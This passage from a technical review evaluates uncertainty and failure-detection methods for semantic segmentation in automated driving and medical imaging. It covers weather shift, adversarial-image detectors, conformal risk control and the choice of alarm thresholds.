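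Some of MetaSeg's disadvantage comes from very small segments, because its classifier was trained only on segments with an interior but tested on all segments. When Kang and colleagues scored only segments with an interior, its AUROC for SegFormer on Cityscapes rose from 0.736 to 0.805, matching the failure probability. For DeepLab on the first ACDC set, its AUROC was still lower than the failure probability's, at 0.734 against 0.770. Training on the smallest segments as well might close the gap on familiar images, but probably not on images taken in bad weather.

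The DeepLab results on Cityscapes also show why AUROC is not enough. MetaSeg had a higher AUROC than the failure probability, but removal with MetaSeg left slightly more false segments. AUROC pools the segments of all images and covers every threshold, while segments are removed separately in each image at one budget.

### What the weather study leaves out

The results include only predicted segments, so their most important gap is missed objects. For example, a pedestrian whom the network labels as road in fog is not counted in the 57.6%. The label map could therefore be considerably worse than it appears from these figures.

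ACDC has the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, so the study covers changed conditions but not the detection of unknown objects. Segments count equally regardless of size, so removing a three-pixel segment uses as much of the budget as removing a bus.

Kang and colleagues added the MetaSeg comparison after seeing results on the same ACDC images. Their confidence intervals treat images as independent, although the first ACDC set comes from only 21 sequences, and omit the variation from retraining the models. These statistical limits matter for the small differences between MetaSeg and the failure probability, but they hardly affect the much larger drop between Cityscapes and ACDC.

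Kang and colleagues also trained more flexible models on the failure probability and all 37 inputs used to compute it. The forecasts and the selection both improved for all three networks, but only on Cityscapes. It is unknown whether the improvement holds when the weather changes.

### Images altered on purpose

Unlike changes in weather, adversarial changes are deliberate. They alter an image too slightly for people to notice but make a network produce wrong labels. *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) proposed using the network's uncertainty to detect them. Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024) tested the idea on five networks and many kinds of alteration in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*.

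The detector classifies whole images. It averages the entropy, two other dispersion measures and the probability of each class over the image, then passes these 22 numbers to a small classifier. In one version, this classifier was a logistic regression trained on ordinary images and images with one mild kind of alteration, then tested on other kinds. Its average accuracy was 89.4%, but this figure uses the best threshold for each case, which would not be known in real use.

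The detector works because many alterations leave the network uncertain in the affected areas. It did poorly when the altered image produced large areas of wrong but confident labels. It was also weaker on transformer networks, where the alterations changed fewer labels. Alterations that removed a single class, such as pedestrians, were surprisingly easy to detect, with an AUROC between 0.8 and 1.0 for DeepLabv3+.

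A later test in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues, 2026) gave less favourable results. It required one threshold to work for all kinds and strengths of alteration, including image noise. Mean entropy had an AUROC of 95.7% on one kind and 45.0% on another, where predictions were slightly more certain on altered images than on ordinary ones. Its AUROC across all alterations was 71.6%. The trained detector from the earlier work reached 74.8%, and it did well mainly on the kind of alteration it was trained on.

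Görnhardt and colleagues propose changing the network's output instead. Each class gets a code of zeros and ones, and any two codes differ in half their positions. With 19 classes, the codes need at least 32 positions. The network predicts each position separately, so an altered image can produce a combination that fits no mixture of classes, and the size of the mismatch is the alarm score. The best version had an overall AUROC of 80.2% without training on altered images, which is an improvement but would still mean many false alarms or many misses. Label accuracy stayed the same on Cityscapes but fell slightly on another dataset.

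In these experiments, the alterations targeted the segmentation network, not the detector. Maag and colleagues explicitly assume that the detector stays private. An attacker who knows the detector can try to cause wrong labels while keeping its score normal. *USAD* (2026), a study of image classification, tests its detector against an attacker with full access to both the classifier and the detector. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) does the same for an entropy-based defence, using attackers who keep the entropy at the level of ordinary images.

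The same problem applies directly to segmentation, although neither study is about segmentation. The network computes entropy from the image, so an attacker who knows the network and can change the image can try to control the entropy too. The 89.4% is best read as a result against attackers who do not know that a detector exists.

### A checklist for a fair test

- Keep the objects, streets and drives in the test separate from those used to train the segmentation network, the outlier retraining and the segment classifier.
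- Fix the alarm threshold on familiar data and leave it alone. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* selects its default threshold on the test data, FPR95 sets a new one for every dataset, and Kang and colleagues remove a fixed share of segments, so none of them measures what happens to a threshold that a developer has already built into a car.
- Compare with simple baselines at an equal budget. Let every method remove the same number of segments per image or raise the same number of false alarms. The baselines should include segment size, the mean probability margin and any failure score the system already has.
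- Count whole objects, including those with no proposal, and state how much overlap makes an object "found". Report misses by object size and false alarms per image.
- Change the weather, the camera and the location one at a time where possible, then together. For each condition, report how many segments were false before the system removed any, so that a worse segmentation network is not mistaken for a worse warning.
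- Treat each drive or patient as one unit when calculating uncertainty. If a system found all 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21, its true miss rate could still be as high as 0.8% (at 95% confidence), and higher still because many of the images show the same few streets.
- Where someone could gain from deceiving the system, include altered images of kinds that the detector has not seen, and at least one attacker who knows how the detector works.

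## Deciding what a warning should trigger

Even after a score passes such tests, the developer has to choose a threshold and a response. A car has to slow down or keep its speed, and a hospital has to accept an outline or send it to a doctor. The developer often has to reduce millions of pixel scores to one number before applying the threshold.

### One number for a whole image

Hospitals often accept or refer a whole scan, so they need one score per scan. That score is usually the plain average of the uncertainty over all pixels, which can hide high uncertainty in the region that matters.

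In a hypothetical example, images A and B are each 100 by 100 pixels. Image A has an uncertainty of 0.05 everywhere. Image B has an uncertainty of 0.9 in a patch of 20 by 20 pixels and 0.01 elsewhere. The average is 0.050 for A and 0.046 for B, so B looks safer by this measure despite its suspicious patch.

Other summaries keep more of the pattern:

- The patch maximum slides a window over the image, averages the uncertainty inside it and keeps the highest result.
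- The balanced class average takes the mean within each predicted foreground class and then averages these means, so a small lesion counts as much as a large organ.
- The foreground-sized average uses only the most uncertain pixels in the image, and takes as many of them as the network assigned to the foreground.

In the table, the network labels 1,600 pixels of each image as organ. Images B and C have the same uncertainty map, but the network labels the uncertain patch as lesion in B and as background in C.

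| Summary | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Patch maximum (20 by 20) | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Balanced class average | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Foreground-sized average | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The balanced class average fails on image C because it leaves out the background, and a missed lesion is labelled as background. The uncertainty values in *IMPACT-Seg* have the same problem. The patch maximum works on images B and C, but it depends on the window size. With a window of 50 by 50 pixels, the score for both images drops from 0.90 to 0.15.

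Averaging only the pixels above a fixed threshold can lower the score even when every pixel becomes more uncertain. Suppose two pixels have an uncertainty of 0.9, seven have 0.65, and the threshold is 0.7. The score is 0.9. If all nine values rise by 0.1, the seven lower pixels also pass the threshold, and the score falls to 0.81.

Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026), in *Better than Average*, combine several summaries in a density model. They describe each uncertainty map by a list of numbers $f_U$, which includes averages of the kinds above and three measures of spatial structure. Each spatial measure is the share of the total uncertainty that lies in a certain kind of region, such as clusters or edges. They then fit a mixture of Gaussian clouds, with density $p$, to the lists from familiar images. The score of a new image is

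$$u_{\text{image}} = -\log p(f_U)$$

An image gets a high score if its combination of summaries is rare among familiar images, even if its average uncertainty is normal. Fitting the method requires a large, representative set of familiar images.

### Different winners for different tasks

Guarino and colleagues compared these summaries in ten settings with tissue images, lung scans, microscopic organisms, crops and street scenes. They used Monte Carlo dropout to produce the pixel scores. For OoD detection, they tested how well the summaries separated familiar images from images with a known change, such as tissue from another medical centre. For failure detection, they tested how well the summaries ranked images by how bad their outlines were.

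For OoD detection, the plain average was close to guessing in six of the ten settings. It did well where the change raised uncertainty over much of the image, such as with large malignant lung nodules. The best methods were the density model and two class averages, one balanced and one weighted by class size.

For failure detection, the foreground-sized average was the best summary, followed by the balanced class average and the density models. The class average weighted by size did poorly because it gives little weight to small objects, where many of the errors were. The plain average performed worst.

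Results on the Lizard tissue images differed even more between the two tasks. The network failed silently there, giving confident but wrong labels. The density model was poor at telling images of the new centre from familiar ones but good at finding badly segmented images. Guarino and colleagues explain that the images with the rarest combinations of summaries had large errors but did not come mainly from the new centre. A hospital that wants to catch bad outlines should therefore not choose a summary based on how well it recognises scans from another hospital.

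No summary was best in every case, so a developer who has labelled failures should use them to compare several. Without labelled failures, the density model is a reasonable default for scans. For a car, the patch maximum or the OoD proposals themselves make more sense, because the car has to locate the object.

### Accepting some images and referring the rest

Selective prediction means accepting the images with the best scores and referring the others to a person. Coverage is the share of images that the system accepts, and risk is the average error among them, often measured as 1 minus the Dice coefficient. Lowering coverage should lower risk. The curve of risk against coverage shows how much human review each gain in quality requires.

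In *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, Gupta and Singla (2026) ranked 1,223 images of polyps (growths in the bowel) by how well the outlines from two separately trained networks agreed.

| Coverage | Mean Dice of accepted images |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.731 |
| 90% | 0.787 |
| 80% | 0.861 |
| 50% | 0.911 |
| 10% | 0.945 |

Referring a fifth of the images appears to raise the quality a lot, but the much simpler rule of referring only those on which the main network drew nothing does nearly as well. There were 177 such images, with a Dice of about 0, and referring them leaves a mean Dice of about 0.855 at 86% coverage. Agreement between networks mainly helps when more images than that are referred, and the mean rises to 0.911 at half coverage. A hospital could not refer every empty outline, however, because most video frames in a real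 examination contain no polyp.

A system can also refer single pixels. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* tests this on retinal vessels and finds that the rule for choosing pixels matters as much as the uncertainty score. With Monte Carlo dropout and one threshold for all images, referring 33% of the pixels lowered the error rate among the accepted pixels by 27%. A different rule, which multiplied the uncertainty by how close the probability was to 0.5, referred 11% of the pixels and lowered the error rate by 49%.

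The best result came from test-time augmentation, where referring the most uncertain quarter of each image lowered the error rate from 6.4% to 1.3%, an 80% reduction. That figure may be optimistic, because another table in the same paper gives a best reduction of only 75% with 30% of pixels referred. A doctor would also find it hard to review a quarter of the pixels in scattered fragments.

### A threshold with a guarantee

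A risk-coverage curve describes past images. Conformal risk control turns such data into a threshold with a guarantee for new ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from a setting $\lambda$ that makes the system more cautious as it grows, for example by enlarging the area it warns about. For each of $n$ labelled calibration images, $L_i(\lambda)$ is a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of wrong pixels outside the warned area. The method chooses the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies

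$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable average loss. With 99 images and $\alpha = 0.10$, the losses may add up to at most 9, so their mean must be no higher than 9.1%. With nine images they must add up to 0. With fewer than nine, no setting satisfies the condition and the system has to warn about everything.

The added 1 stands for the new image. Its loss is unknown, so the formula assumes the worst possible value. If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that their order carries no information, it is equally likely to be any one of the $n+1$ images. Its expected loss is then at most the average over all of them, and so

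$$\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)] \le \alpha$$

where $\hat\lambda$ is the chosen setting. The proof also requires that the loss never rises as $\lambda$ grows. It makes no assumption about the network, so the guarantee holds even for a bad uncertainty score, although the warned area may then cover most of the image.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on polyp images with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10% missed polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits, the system missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. The guarantee applies to the average over calibration sets and new images, not to any particular patient.

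OoD input breaks exchangeability because it comes from a different distribution than the calibration images. Examples are a foggy image when every calibration image was taken on a clear day, and an image of a crate when no calibration image contains an unknown object. The guarantee therefore no longer applies in the cases where a developer most wants a warning.

In *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026) set a threshold for each of 12 organs on one CT dataset, so that the network would miss at most 10% of the organ on average. On 163 scans from another dataset, the average missed share exceeded 10% for seven organs. For the duodenum, it rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. Both adrenal glands stayed within the limit, but only because their thresholds were zero and marked the whole scan as adrenal gland. Only the bladder, liver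 and stomach met the limit with a useful threshold.

New thresholds from 25 local scans restored the limit for six organs with acceptable precision. The method used to set them is stricter than conformal risk control because it limits the average loss with high probability over the choice of calibration scans. Conformal risk control needed only 10 to 15 local scans, but it let more individual scans exceed the limit. With 25 local scans, 17.4% exceeded it for the worst organ, compared with at most 1.0% under the stricter method. Adhikary and colleagues took all their local scans from one site, so other hospitals may need more.

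### Warnings near and far from the outline

A guarantee that holds on average can also miss important errors. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* shows this for photographs of skin lesions and ultrasound images of the breast. A second network predicts how likely each pixel is to be mislabeled. The system leaves the outline unchanged and highlights the riskiest pixels for a reviewer. The target is to leave no more than 20% of the mislabeled pixels outside the highlighted area, averaged over images with errors.

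Most wrong pixels lie close to the predicted outline, where a reviewer would look anyway. One threshold for the whole image can meet the target by highlighting pixels near the outline, while a missed part of a lesion further away gets no warning. The remedy is to split each image into a band within 5 pixels of the outline and the rest, and to apply conformal risk control to each part separately. The threshold for each part is set using only images with errors in that part.

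| Test result | Skin, one threshold | Skin, two thresholds | Breast, one threshold | Breast, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed errors near the outline | 13.7% | 18.8% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Missed errors elsewhere | 31.8% | 19.3% | 36.4% | 20.9% |
| Average highlighted area | 9.8% | 11.4% | 15.1% | 20.0% |
| Highlighted area, 95th percentile | 19.6% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 38.5% |
| Overlooked lesion regions with a warning | 72.2% | 81.8% | 61.1% | 76.3% |

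The separate thresholds find more of the dangerous errors, and on skin images they add a modest amount of highlighting on average. They add more on breast images, where one image in twenty has at least 38.5% of its area highlighted. In the last row, a region counts as found if the highlighting covers a tenth of it, so a reviewer may still have to work out how far the region extends.

The 20.9% on breast images is consistent with the guarantee, which concerns an average over many calibration and test sets. Over 500 repeated splits, the far-region figure averaged 19.3% but exceeded 20% in 43% of the splits. The breast dataset also lacks patient identifiers, so several images may show the same patient, which would weaken the assumption behind the guarantee.

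On skin photographs from another source, the old thresholds missed 26.2% of the far errors. Resetting them with 100 labelled local images lowered the average miss rate to 19.3% and raised the highlighted area from 13.9% to 16.2%, so this could help a hospital that can label that many images. However, new thresholds cannot correct a risk map that is wrong. In one test image, the network missed a small lesion completely, the risk map barely responded, and the system highlighted only part of the lesion. In another, the network confidently predicted a lesion that wasn't there, and the system gave no warning inside it.

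The choice of target strongly affects the workload. Lowering the target from 20% to 10% raised the highlighted area from 11.4% to 18.9% on skin images and from 20.0% to 30.9% on breast images. A hospital would have to decide how much review time it is willing to spend to avoid missing a region.

### When the segmentation itself collapses

A threshold is useful only while the score still separates correct pixels from wrong ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* degraded retinal images with noise and blur, and also lowered the resolution in the strong version. The AUROC in the table measures how well uncertainty ranks wrong pixels above correct ones. The last column shows how much the error rate falls after the system refers the most uncertain pixels.

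| Degradation | Dice | AUROC | Reduction in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 | 45.6% |
| Mild | 0.517 | 0.648 | 7.9% |
| Strong | 0.186 | 0.655 | 25.0% |

Under strong degradation, the AUROC fell much less than the Dice coefficient. The paper treats this as a sign of robustness, but at a Dice of 0.186 the outline is useless, and referring some of its pixels cannot make it usable. Mild degradation is more worrying because the outlines still look partly usable, yet referring uncertain pixels removes almost none of the errors.

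*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* recommends switching from flagging pixels to flagging whole images when the AUROC drops below about 0.70. Switching is sensible, but the threshold is hard to use because measuring the AUROC requires labelled images from the new conditions. Even on clean images, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 across cross-validation runs, and the degradation test used only 20 images. A direct check of image quality, such as a measure of blur, needs no labels and could trigger the switch earlier.

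How well entropy detects failures also depends on the kind of degradation. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) tested entropy on brain tumour images with several artificial faults. After a change in contrast, entropy separated failed from successful outlines almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.992. When something covered part of the image, the AUROC was 0.293, which means that failed outlines tended to have lower entropy than successful ones. Of these faults, a covered area is the closest to an unknown object on a road, so good results with noise or contrast are weak evidence that entropy would detect failures caused by such objects.

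### Asking a second network

Two networks can disagree about an image even when both are confident. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) compared one network with an ensemble of three on 271 brain scans. The single network's confidence barely changed under severe distortion, while disagreement within the ensemble rose by about 23% when brightness was distorted and 31% when the scans were blurred. The outlines became only slightly worse, so the test does not show how either measure responds when segmentation fails badly.

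In their polyp study, Gupta and Singla counted an outline as failed if its Dice score was below 0.5, and predicted failure from the overlap between two networks' outlines.

| Signal | AUROC, all images | AUROC without empty outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Second network with a different architecture | 0.960 | 0.876 |
| Second network with the same architecture | 0.923 | 0.783 |
| Roundness of the outline | 0.927 | 0.709 |
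| Test-time augmentation | 0.905 | 0.621 |
| MedSAM, prompted with the first outline | 0.863 | – |

Empty outlines make every signal look better because they are always failures in this dataset and are easy to spot. The right-hand column is therefore the fairer test, although the set of images there is slightly different for the same-architecture network. Using a different architecture seems worthwhile, and both separately trained networks beat test-time augmentation.

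MedSAM, a large pretrained medical network, did worst on the full set despite its very different design. Its prompt was a box around the first network's outline, so it segmented the same region. If the first network outlined a fold of bowel instead of a polyp, MedSAM would tend to outline the fold too. SAM 2 could fail in the same way when checking the label map of a street scene if its prompts came from that map.

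Gupta and Singla trained all the networks except MedSAM on images from the same dataset, so the networks could also make the same mistakes. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* reduces this risk by combining programs with different methods and training data. Three of its five programs together were as accurate as all five and cut the emissions from running them by about 82%. Their disagreement flagged gross failures and rose with the severity of motion artefacts.

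A hospital that can run only one network can instead test how its tumour outlines respond to changes in scan style. Le, Tran and Le (2026), in *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, change the mean and spread of the network's internal features to match those of other training scans, then measure how much the outline changes. An outline that changes a lot is suspect because it depends heavily on the style of the scan.

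Averaged over four pairings of training and test data, this signal had an AUROC of 0.873, about the same as disagreement among three networks (0.872). Combining it with entropy raised the AUROC to 0.891. Le and colleagues chose this combination using the same benchmark, so its small lead over the three-network ensemble may not hold on others.

Their results also indicate the clinical workload. They defined the worst 20% of outlines as failures and measured how many a doctor would find by reviewing the 20% with the highest scores. Using the combined signal, the doctor would find 67%. For every 100 scans, the doctor would review 20, of which about 13 would be failures and seven would be acceptable, and would miss the other seven failures.

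### Choosing a response

A car can respond to a warning with milder actions than emergency braking, such as easing off the accelerator, increasing the distance to the vehicle ahead, or pointing another sensor at the suspicious spot. A false alarm has different consequences for each action, so each needs its own threshold. The rule described for setting the segment classifier's threshold applies to each action separately.

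Suppose that easing off needlessly does 1 unit of harm and failing to ease off when there is an obstacle does 50. The car should then ease off once the probability of an obstacle exceeds 1/(1 + 50), or 2%. If braking hard needlessly does 20 units of harm, because it may cause a rear-end collision, and failing to brake for an obstacle does 100, the threshold for hard braking is 20/(20 + 100), or 17%. These figures are invented, but they show why one alarm threshold for all actions is a poor design. The rule also needs reliable probabilities, and MetaSeg's became much less reliable in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

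Handing control to the driver is too slow for a single obstacle. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to an ordinary takeover request before the car starts to stop itself. A car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres in that time and would usually have reached the crate. For an imminent collision, the regulation instead requires the car to make an emergency manoeuvre. Handover suits lasting conditions, such as fog that makes the whole label map doubtful.

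In medicine, the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system can disregard or override its output, and mentions the danger of relying on it too much. Highlighted areas could increase this danger. A doctor who checks only the highlighted part of a skin image would miss about a fifth of the wrong pixels far from the outline. Neither the UN regulation nor the AI Act specifies an uncertainty score or a maximum false alarm rate for segmentation.

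It is also unclear how much warnings help in practice. Neither *Region-aware error triage* nor *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* tested whether doctors work faster or correct more errors with warnings. Both estimated effort from the number of pixels, but one large region is easier to review than many fragments of the same total size.

### False alarms per hour

Benchmarks report false alarms per image, which makes the alarms look rarer than they would be on a road. In the LostAndFound test, the retrained network with a segment classifier left 290 false alarms in 1,203 images, or 0.24 per image. The table assumes that a camera delivers 10 frames per second, or 36,000 per hour, and that each false object stays flagged for 10 frames in a row. Only the per-image rate comes from a test.

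| False alarms per frame | Flagged objects per hour, counted in every frame | Separate alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 8,640 | 864 |
| 0.01 | 360 | 36 |
| 0.001 | 36 | 3.6 |
| 0.0001 | 3.6 | 0.36 |

At the false-alarm rate from LostAndFound, the car would react to a new false object about every four seconds. Ordinary roads may produce fewer false alarms than these test scenes, but the rate would have to fall several hundredfold before a driver would tolerate even gentle braking.

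Real unknown obstacles are also rare. If a car meets one every 100 hours, again an assumption, the lowest rate in the table still means 36 false alarms for each real obstacle. Drivers would probably learn to ignore a warning light that was wrong that often. Slowing the car slightly, which needs no reaction from the driver, might be acceptable.

Requiring an alarm in three consecutive frames filters out detections that flicker in and out. At 10 frames per second, this delays the response by only 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. The rule does not filter out an unusual manhole cover that looks suspicious in every frame. Dismissing it would require a second source, such as lidar.

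### Storing cases for relabelling

Even a false alarm can be useful if the system stores the image. Developers can group and label the stored objects, as in the experiment with tractors, and use the false alarms as examples for the segment classifier. Storing an image doesn't affect how the vehicle drives, so its threshold can be much lower than the threshold for braking.

Resetting a conformal threshold, however, requires a random sample of images from the new road or hospital, including images that raised no alarm. Stored alarms are unsuitable because the system selected them for their high scores, so they are not exchangeable with the images it will process next. A threshold calibrated on them would suit only suspicious images.

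Checking a random sample of accepted images is also the most direct way to find silent failures, which by definition raise no alarm. If people check 300 such images and find no failures, the failure rate among all accepted images could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At 36,000 frames per hour, that would mean up to 360 silent failures per hour.
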